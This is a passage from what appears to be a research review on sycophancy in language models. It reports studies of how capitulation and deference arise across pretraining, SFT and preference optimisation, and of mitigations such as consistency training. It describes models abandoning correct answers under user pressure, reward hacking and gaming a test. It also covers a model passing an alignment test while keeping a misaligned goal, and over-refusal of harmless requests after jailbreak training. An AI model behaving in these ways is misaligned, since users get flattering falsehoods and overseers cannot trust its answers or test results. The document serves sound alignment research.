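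On SycEval, sycophancy fell after pretraining in all three models. It rose on the other two benchmarks, mostly before preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that preference optimisation is not the main cause of sycophancy. After SFT, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference optimisation.

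Expressing sycophancy after SFT as a percentage of the final score understates the contribution of later stages, especially on the Perez benchmark, where a neutral model scores 50%. OLMo 3 had 85% of its final score after SFT, but 68% of its eventual gain over the neutral score (29.6 of 43.5 points). Most of the remaining increase came during RLVR, after preference optimisation had ended.

The table also leaves out changes between checkpoints. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% by the end of mid-training, and SFT then more than doubled it, but in the table the score appears to decline steadily. Most of the capitulation in the SFT model was therefore not simply left over from pretraining.

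Yang and colleagues also extracted a sycophancy direction from each final model and measured how strongly the training data activated it. On average, SFT and preference data activated it to a similar degree in two of the three families, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four datasets that activated it most in each family were also SFT datasets. This comparison cannot show how much each stage contributed, because preference optimisation learns from the difference between two answers, and the chosen answers activated the direction more on average than the rejected ones in all three families. Much of the SFT data also came from commercial models that had themselves undergone preference optimisation, so SFT may have passed on some of the effects of preference optimisation.

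### Correcting for how firmly a model held its answer

A fall in the number of changed answers may mean that a model pays less attention to the user, or only that it was more certain to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate these explanations in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, where a lineage is a base model and the models trained from it. They read the probability of each lettered option, first without a suggestion and then with one, and calculate:

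- The gap, ln(p(own answer)/p(suggested answer)), measured without the suggestion. This is how firmly the model holds its answer against that alternative.
- The push, which is how much the suggestion reduces the gap.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and a wrong one 20%, so the gap is 0.92. After post-training, the probabilities are 95% and 1%, and the gap is 4.55. A push of 2 toward the wrong answer changes the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's, although the suggestion influences both models equally.

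Post-training made the typical lead of a model's own answer about two to twenty times as large, depending on the model and dataset, but raised accuracy much less. Because of this larger lead, post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models when a simple suggestion came before the question, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as strongly.

Every base model already showed deference. A professor's claim moved the model's answer more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and "I insist" moved it more than "I think the answer might be". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on four datasets, and the direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. However, the difference in effect between the strongest and weakest suggestions grew from only one or two units of log-odds in the base models to several times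 that in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral after post-training.

Part of this effect comes from mentioning an option's letter rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which answer is correct, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, the effect of the professor's statement was only about one unit larger than that of mentioning the letter.

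Capitulation, by contrast, was more common in the released models than in the base models. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by the size of the gap to compare models at similar levels of certainty. The three base models that could be tested abandoned at most 20% of their answers in almost every group, and close to none of their most certain answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

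This capitulation was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the rate was highest after SFT and DPO lowered it, but in OLMo-2 the rate rose at every post-training stage.

Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched answers on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2 switched from all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5 was an exception, switching from nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. Base and post-trained models also differ less clearly here, because the base version of Llama 3.1 switched about half the time at every level of certainty.

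Correcting for how firmly models hold their answers does not resolve every disagreement about deference. Gupta and colleagues found that four of five base models followed misleading cues less than 4% as often as their post-trained versions. In OLMo-2, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. Base models hold their answers less firmly, which should make them switch more often, so firmness cannot explain why they rarely switched. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different cues, and only a direct comparison could show which difference matters.

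### The same amount of yielding on different questions

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. Each test began with a short moral scenario, such as somebody putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated the opposite opinion, questioned the verdict or made a neutral remark.

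Models also change their verdicts without being pressed. OLMo-3 7B did so with an average probability of 46% at the end of its first pretraining stage. Huang and Cai therefore subtract the probability of a change after the neutral remark from the probability after an opposing opinion.

By this measure, most lineages yielded to users before post-training began. OLMo-3 7B's score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when data containing instructions entered the mixture. K2-Horizon already yielded at its first available checkpoint. Apertus stayed low throughout pretraining, even though its data included some instruction-like text, and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT. The average score changed by a median of 0.11 between the base and released models, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

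This seems to contradict the finding that capitulation is mostly a product of post-training, but the tests differed in several ways. Yao and colleagues used factual questions that the model itself had answered correctly, usually with four options. Huang and Cai used moral judgments with two possible verdicts, and the model had not chosen the one it was defending. With only two verdicts, even a vague objection points to the alternative. Yao and colleagues found that their base models capitulated more often on one dataset of two-option questions, which suggests that the number of options explains part of the difference.

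An average can stay the same while the questions behind it change. If a model gives in on 30 of 100 questions both before and after a stage of training, the two sets may be identical, or they may share only the nine questions expected by chance. Huang and Cai call the pattern of yielding across questions an item map, and they measure how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the released model's map. Their score is

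1 − (prediction error using the neutral responses and the map)/(prediction error using the neutral responses alone).

If the neutral responses alone leave an error of 100 and adding the earlier map reduces it to 15, the score is 0.85. Both parts of the fraction include the neutral responses so that questions on which a checkpoint would have changed its verdict anyway don't raise its score.

The median score for base models was 0.03, so a base model's responses to pressure predicted almost nothing about where its descendant would yield. The pattern formed during post-training. On OLMo-3 7B's two main routes, the SFT checkpoints scored 0.53 and 0.89, and the DPO checkpoints scored 0.92 and 0.91.

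Models with the same base could have different weaknesses. Hermes-3 and Meta's own Instruct model both come from Llama 3.1 8B. When the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, the probability that Hermes-3 changed its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while for Meta's model it rose from 49% to 60%. The Tülu 3 8B checkpoint after preference optimisation removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a model trained from the same base by a different method.

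The pattern did sometimes survive from the base model. Five versions of OLMo-3 7B were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning and no SFT. The base model's map scored between 0.33 and 0.94 on these versions, so how much of the original pattern remained depended on the kind of later training.

### How preference optimisation can amplify agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when preference optimisation makes a model agree more. RLHF usually maximises reward while penalising departures from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

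Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. If β is 1 and agreement earns one more unit of reward than correction, the share of agreement becomes

0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7) = 54%.

If agreement earns one unit less reward, its share falls to 14%. Optimisation can only reweight what the model already does, so a model that agrees 0.1% of the time would reach only 0.27% under the first reward.

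With weak optimisation, the kind of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common, but with strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth earns 5. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.5, and becomes slightly rarer when β is 0.1. But when β is 1, the average of e^(βr) is 15.7 for agreement and 2.7 for correction, so agreement becomes much more common.

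The rewards come from human comparisons, but the reward model may not favour agreement even if most comparisons do. Under the usual model of preferences, the average difference in reward equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs of answers and 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is −0.09, because the strong preference for correction in one pair outweighs the weak preferences for agreement in the other nine.

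Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement earns a higher reward than correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they used a reward model to select the best of several ordinary answers, increasing the number of answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and reduced it on the others.

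These results help explain why Yang and colleagues found that the preference stage raised some scores and lowered others. The overall effect depends on which prompts a benchmark contains and how strongly the reward favours agreement on each. A reward that favours correction on most prompts can reduce average sycophancy while increasing it on the rest.

### Capitulation from data that do not show it

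DPO's implicit reward can favour capitulation even if the training data contain no examples of it. Blank and colleagues measured how often OLMo-3 7B abandoned correct answers to 1,000 factual questions under 11 different challenges. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same after RLVR.

About half of the DPO data paired a chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with a rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model writes better answers but capitulates 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a capitulation rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below its level before DPO.

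The data looked harmless. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. In 11 of these, a user corrected a fact, but the model never gave up a correct answer. The chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%).

DPO can still transfer the behaviour when one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. The reward that best explains the labels is then the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer. This reward is higher for anything the first model does more often than the second, including capitulating in conversations that never appear in the data. Consistent with this explanation, the log ratio of the two models' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation among 15 newly trained models.

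The capitulation does not seem to come from any small group of examples. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious pairs without reducing it, while about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also could not locate the source, and removing 30,000 pairs with a different detector reduced the behaviour only slightly.

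Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 and found an increase of only 3.3 points at DPO. Their rebuttals included arguments and citations, and the SFT model already scored 60.5%. Blank and colleagues instead used short objections that the SFT model usually resisted. A test with strong objections may barely show a tendency to yield to weak ones.

Tülu 3 shows that the outcome depends on the data. In the official version, capitulation fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with new ones from the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled. On OLMo-3's data, SFT on the chosen answers alone raised capitulation less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers also mattered.

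### Persistence and re-creation

The best evidence that sycophancy persists concerns deference. Base models already rank sources by credibility, and post-training leaves most of that ranking in place. As with the yellow squares, later training may put little pressure on the ranking to change, since a professor usually is more reliable than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The persona vectors persist in a weaker sense, because they show only what a model can be made to do.

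The evidence suggests that later training stages re-create capitulation more than they preserve it. SmolLM3 lost most of it in mid-training and regained much of it in SFT, and the swapped labels in OLMo-3 show that one stage can create or nearly eliminate it, depending on the data. The item maps also show that even a lineage with a steady average usually ends up yielding on different questions. A filter that kept whatever stayed constant between the base and released models could therefore keep sycophancy if it compared averages but reject it if it compared individual questions.

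The name of a training stage does not reliably show whether models become more sycophantic during it. OLMo-3 7B began to yield much more during mid-training, before post-training, but the change coincided with the introduction of instruction data. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen2.5 was the only base model that readily followed cues. Its developers had used post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which the researchers suggest may explain the result, though they could not test this.

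### Whether sycophancy is a shortcut

Like a shortcut, a claim in the prompt can predict the right answer in training, because people's claims are often true. Deferring to the claim can also be the right response. Suppose a model answering a four-option question considers A three times as likely as B, and a user who is right 80% of the time says B. If the user's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the claim multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.8/(0.2/3), or 12. B is then four times as likely as A, so the model should switch. If it had initially considered A a hundred times as likely as B, it should have kept its answer.

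Using the user's claim as evidence is therefore part of what designers want. The shortcut would be to follow the claim without weighing it against other evidence, as OLMo-2 did when it gave up its firmest answers as readily as its least firm ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, and it fails when the user is wrong about a question the model would otherwise answer correctly.

If a reward model gives higher scores to agreement for its own sake, agreement is a shortcut relative to the designers' goal but not relative to the reward. This is a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because a model must agree with users to maximise the reward. More data of the same kind would not correct it.

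OLMo-3's capitulation to user objections fits the definition of a shortcut least well. The preference data contained almost no objections from users, so giving in to one could not predict which answer was chosen. The model instead learned the behaviour from a general difference between two other models. None of these studies tested whether sycophancy is easier to learn than accuracy. In the fine-tuning experiments that ranked 37 features by strength, sycophancy was among the weakest.

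## When a robustness filter keeps a misaligned cue

A misaligned cue is a shortcut in a model's behaviour, such as agreeing with the user because agreement earned reward. Developers might hope to remove such cues with a robustness filter, without having to identify them first. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Intended features are stable in the sense that the filter tests.
2. Misaligned cues are not.
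3. The test really measures that kind of stability.
4. The features that pass will govern the model's later behaviour.

Intended features are not always stable. With stronger weight decay, 15 of Chou and Hoang's transformers learned the intended rule and then lost it. A filter could still work if the intended feature is stable in one way and developers test for that kind of stability, but they need to know something about the feature to choose the test. Digit shape, for example, predicts the label equally well in every environment, but a deliberate change to the pixels could disguise it.

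Misaligned cues can be stable too, if their correlation with the label stays the same in all the data available to the filter. Collecting more varied data works against cues that are accidents of data collection, such as a metal token in one hospital's X-rays. It works less well against a cue that comes from the people who judge a model's answers, because raters with the same preference may contribute to every dataset.

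A test can also measure the wrong thing. A network that gives the same answer to every input has perfectly stable answers, and IRMv1's penalty can be zero for a predictor that uses colour. An accuracy check detects the constant answers and a comparison of covariances detects the use of colour, but developers have to know about each problem before they can add the right check.

The results of even a sound test apply only to the model as it was when tested. A suppressed cue may still be decodable, and later training could make the model rely on it again. Developers can respond by filtering after the last stage of training and directly measuring how much the model relies on the cue. A weak remaining shortcut could still determine the answer on new inputs where the intended feature is hard to detect.

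### The odds after filtering

Bayes' rule shows how much a filter helps. Let the odds be the number of intended features divided by the number of misaligned cues. Then

odds after filtering = odds before × (pass rate of intended features)/(pass rate of cues).

Suppose a model could use 100 intended features and 100 misaligned cues. If the robustness filter keeps 90 of the intended features and 20 of the cues, 82% of what it keeps is intended. If it keeps 60 of the intended features and 90 of the cues, only 40% is intended, which is worse than the 50% without a filter.

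A filter that keeps a feature only when all six runs agree had illustrative pass rates of 0.016 for the intended feature and 0.74 for the easy shortcut. If the two were equally common before filtering, only 2% of the features that pass would be intended. That share would rise to more than 99% with the occasional shortcut in place of the easy one.

A good filter can also leave more cues than intended features if few of the candidates are intended features. If only 10 of 100 candidates are intended features, a filter that passes intended features at a rate of 0.9 and cues at a rate of 0.2 leaves 9 intended features and 18 cues. A second test with the same pass rates would improve the odds by another factor of 4.5 if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it measured the same property as the first test, most of the surviving cues would pass again.

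The formula counts features regardless of how much each one affects the output. A single surviving cue with a large weight can override several intended features.

Developers can also train a model to pass the test instead of only using the test for selection. This training may raise the pass rate of cues until the test no longer distinguishes them from intended features. It can still be worthwhile if it makes intended features more common before selection. In the example with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.2, selection alone gives odds of 4.5 to 1, so training that made the test useless for selection would have to produce better odds than that on its own.

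### What lets a cue pass

Each kind of filter has its own weakness.

| Filter | What it keeps | What lets a cue pass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Features that separate runs share | The training data or a common base model favour the cue in every run | A marker rule that two averaged models had both learned |
| Perturbation | Features that small changes do not reverse | The cue is large compared with the change | A shortcut of size 5 under a shift of 1 |
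| Environments | Features that predict the label equally well in every source | The cue is equally reliable in every source | Colour that matches 85% of labels everywhere |
| Persistence | Features that outlast further training | Later data give the model no reason to unlearn the cue | Yellow squares that are absent from the new photographs |

Perturbation tests also exist for reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable if its preference between two answers reverses when they are reworded without changing their substance or which one people prefer. A reward model that favours agreement with the user can pass this test, because rewording an answer this way does not change whether it agrees with the user.

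### How the filters would treat sycophancy

The experiments on sycophancy measured the behaviour without filtering features, so we can only infer how a filter would treat it. If raters reward agreement on every topic, and developers use those ratings in every run, sycophancy could pass both an environment test and an agreement test.

A filter could even discard truth in favour of agreement with the user. Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one and, 60% of the time, choose whichever agrees with the user, regardless of which is true. The true answer then wins 60% of comparisons when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong. If the filter treats these two kinds of conversation as separate environments, it would keep agreement, which predicts the raters' choices equally well in both, and discard truth, whose correlation with approval reverses.

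Balancing the data between the two sides of a controversy would not solve this. Shapira and colleagues point out that this kind of bias follows the user's stance and need not favour either side. A reward model can therefore learn to reward agreement even from balanced data.

The result also depends on how finely the filter divides the data, since sycophancy can look constant on average while varying from question to question. A filter that compared individual questions could reject some accurate behaviour along with the sycophancy, because runs can differ in which questions they answer correctly.

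### Whether early values are sticky

Some writers on AI alignment argue that values may be sticky, meaning that later training has difficulty replacing a goal once a model has acquired it. In the optimistic version, before a model starts to pursue long-term goals, it learns from human text roughly what it means to follow instructions within ethical limits. Training can then attach the model's behaviour to this concept and refine it, which should take a smaller change than building a new goal from nothing.

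In the pessimistic version, the model acquires a misaligned goal first, and later training on an alignment test teaches it to pass the test while keeping that goal. If so, developers should apply such tests early, before the model's values have settled and while it is less able to pass without having the right goal.

A common objection to the optimistic version is that the feedback contains predictable errors. If raters sometimes reward flattery, refining the model's goal to fit their feedback moves that goal towards whatever earns high ratings.

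A persistence filter would also be useless if everything learned early survived later training, because intended and misaligned goals would pass at the same rate. The evidence on sycophancy does not support such general persistence. Models' ranking of sources by credibility mostly survived post-training, but the pattern of questions on which they gave in usually did not.

### Noise and systematic error in feedback

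Random errors in human feedback weaken a preference, but errors that all point the same way can reverse it. Suppose careful raters would prefer a correct answer to a flattering one in 60% of comparisons. If coin flips replace a quarter of their judgments, the correct answer still wins 57.5% of the time. If those judgments all go to the flattering answer instead, the correct one wins only 45%. Collecting more comparisons makes either figure more precise, but in the second case it only gives the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong preference.

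Reward models tolerate a lot of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark after the researchers randomised a quarter of its training labels, competitive with training on clean labels. It scored 0.722 with three quarters randomised, and fell to near chance (0.532) only when all the labels were random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that between 1.4% and 47.8% of labels are noisy in four public preference datasets. It adds that the noise is not uniform, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

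Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain when errors average out, using the example of a rater whose judgment shifts under stress, perhaps after reviewing distressing material. If such shifts are independent and centred on the rater's usual judgment, they act as noise. If they persistently favour one kind of answer, averaging does not remove them, even when the raters work independently. Shared working conditions can also make raters' errors correlated. As with ensembles of reward models, checking for disagreement cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to look for this bias but do not measure it.

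Some evidence suggests that inconsistent ratings do not simply cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets skewed ratings in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters this way is itself a robustness filter, applied to people, and its large effect does not prove that the remaining raters were right.

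Reward models can also add their own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that isolated superficial properties, and found that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

Shapira and colleagues prove their results for a reward model with unlimited data, so the bias towards agreement they describe does not come from small samples. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

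Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement is

(1/β) ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers. In the earlier example with a few very highly rated agreeing answers, these averages were 15.7 and 2.7 at β = 1, which gives a penalty of about 1.8. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement with false claims, so developers must already know which cue they want to remove.

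### Consistency training

Consistency training also starts from a known cue that developers want the model to ignore, such as the user's suggestion. They vary the cue and train the model to respond as it would without it. Like recolouring a digit, this can work even if the cue is equally reliable everywhere.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. They paired each multiple-choice question (the clean prompt) with a version in which the user favours a wrong answer (the wrapped prompt), and compared two ways of training:

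- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had developed earlier, works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then raises the probability of that same answer y to the wrapped prompt. The loss is −log p(y | wrapped prompt).
- Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state. It minimises the squared distance between the activations for the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations for the clean one. The comparison covers only the text with which both prompts end.

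The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on exam questions from MMLU, a large benchmark. For comparison, the researchers also trained with DPO, using the answer to the clean prompt as the chosen response and the answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected response.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
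| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

BCT and ACT changed accuracy on the clean questions by at most 2.5 points. They improved resistance to sycophancy by about 10 points or more in the Gemma models but only slightly in Gemini, which had less room to improve.

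The drawbacks were clearer when Irpan and colleagues used the same methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. BCT reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous, and the share it answered on one test fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. ACT kept this share at 95.2% but still let 52.2% of the attacks succeed. The researchers had not included training data to discourage unnecessary refusals, but they expect that adding it would help.

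Both methods rely on the model already behaving well when the cue is absent. If it does not, consistency training can spread the bad behaviour to more prompts. To avoid this in the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when they were undisguised.

### When the model is already misaligned

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the assumption of good behaviour fails. They trained models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods. These included BCT, ACT, and methods that fine-tune a model on the answers it gives most confidently or repeats in different formats.

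The sycophantic models had learned from problems in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and was always right. Agreeing with the user was therefore a shortcut with no minority examples. In the tests, the user's answer was wrong.

| Trained behaviour | Runs in which it decreased | Mean change with ACT | Mean change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
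| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation in restaurant reviews | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle misbehaviour and reinforces coherent misbehaviour. As evidence of coherence, they compared the answers a small and a large model gave to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, which followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise.

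Other parts of their study complicate this explanation. Fine-tuning models on their own answers without selecting for consistency also reduced reward hacking, but it did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that selection matters more for the coherent behaviour. With selection, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base models but did not rise on average in instruction-trained models. Results varied widely between runs, and the researchers had induced all the misbehaviour artificially. The methods also had little average effect on spurious correlations, which gives little reason to expect them to remove shortcuts in general.

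### Cues that nobody varied

Developers must also choose which cues to vary. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models to ignore one cue, a suggested answer placed before the question. They used BCT, ACT, attention-pattern matching, and rate matching. Rate matching, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards a model for naming the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it.

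All four methods made the cue used in training less effective, but they worked less well on five other kinds of cue, including a false record of the model's earlier answer and misleading worked examples. BCT barely changed how often Llama 3.1 8B followed these other cues.

Moving the familiar suggestion also weakened the protection. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused, and BCT made Llama slightly worse. Training BCT with suggestions in several positions helped when the suggestion came at the end, but halved the benefit for Llama when it came first.

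The models also became less responsive to correct suggestions. On questions that a model would otherwise get wrong, suggesting the right answer lost about as much influence as suggesting a different wrong one. This happens because the training objective is lowest when the model ignores the suggestion altogether, so consistency training removes a source of evidence along with the shortcut. Gupta and colleagues tried training targets that depended on whether the suggestion was right, but these mostly weakened the whole effect. They suggest rewarding correct answers instead, with suggestions that are right about half the time.

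In the trained models, the same attention heads still carried most of the cues' remaining effect. Restoring these heads to their state without the cue corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, while changing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So the methods had mostly reduced the influence of this mechanism without removing it. Further fine-tuning on harmless data made the models follow cues more often, but it did the same to models without consistency training. Most of this increase may therefore be an ordinary effect of fine-tuning.

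### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Another approach rewards answers for being surprisingly common instead of consistent. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys in which nobody knows the correct answers. They sampled 64 responses to each true-or-false question. Each response gave an answer and predicted how often people would answer "true". The main part of an answer's score is

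ln(actual share of that answer/predicted share).

Suppose the user believes that a statement is false, and the predicted share of "false" answers is 50%. If only 40% of the answers are "false", answering "false" scores −0.22, while answering "true" scores 0.18. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. If every response agrees with the user and predicts that all the others will too, they all score zero.

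Before training, adding the user's opinion to a question changed a 3-billion-parameter model's answer 23% of the time. Training reduced this to 4% and raised accuracy on questions that included the opinion from 80% to 93%. The method needed no correct answers, but it used about 80 times as much computing power as fine-tuning on labelled examples, which did slightly better. Three of four other base models did not improve significantly on the same questions. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

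They also found a model that passed the test for the wrong reason. When they removed the reward for accurate predictions, the model began giving nearly the same answer to every question. With one version of the instructions, it appeared much less sycophantic because its answers no longer changed with the user's opinion, but its accuracy fell by 25 points.

Like consistency training, the method can preserve a model's mistakes, because it rewards the model for reporting its beliefs even when they are wrong. It also relies on people to choose the cue, which here was a user's opinion included in every training prompt.
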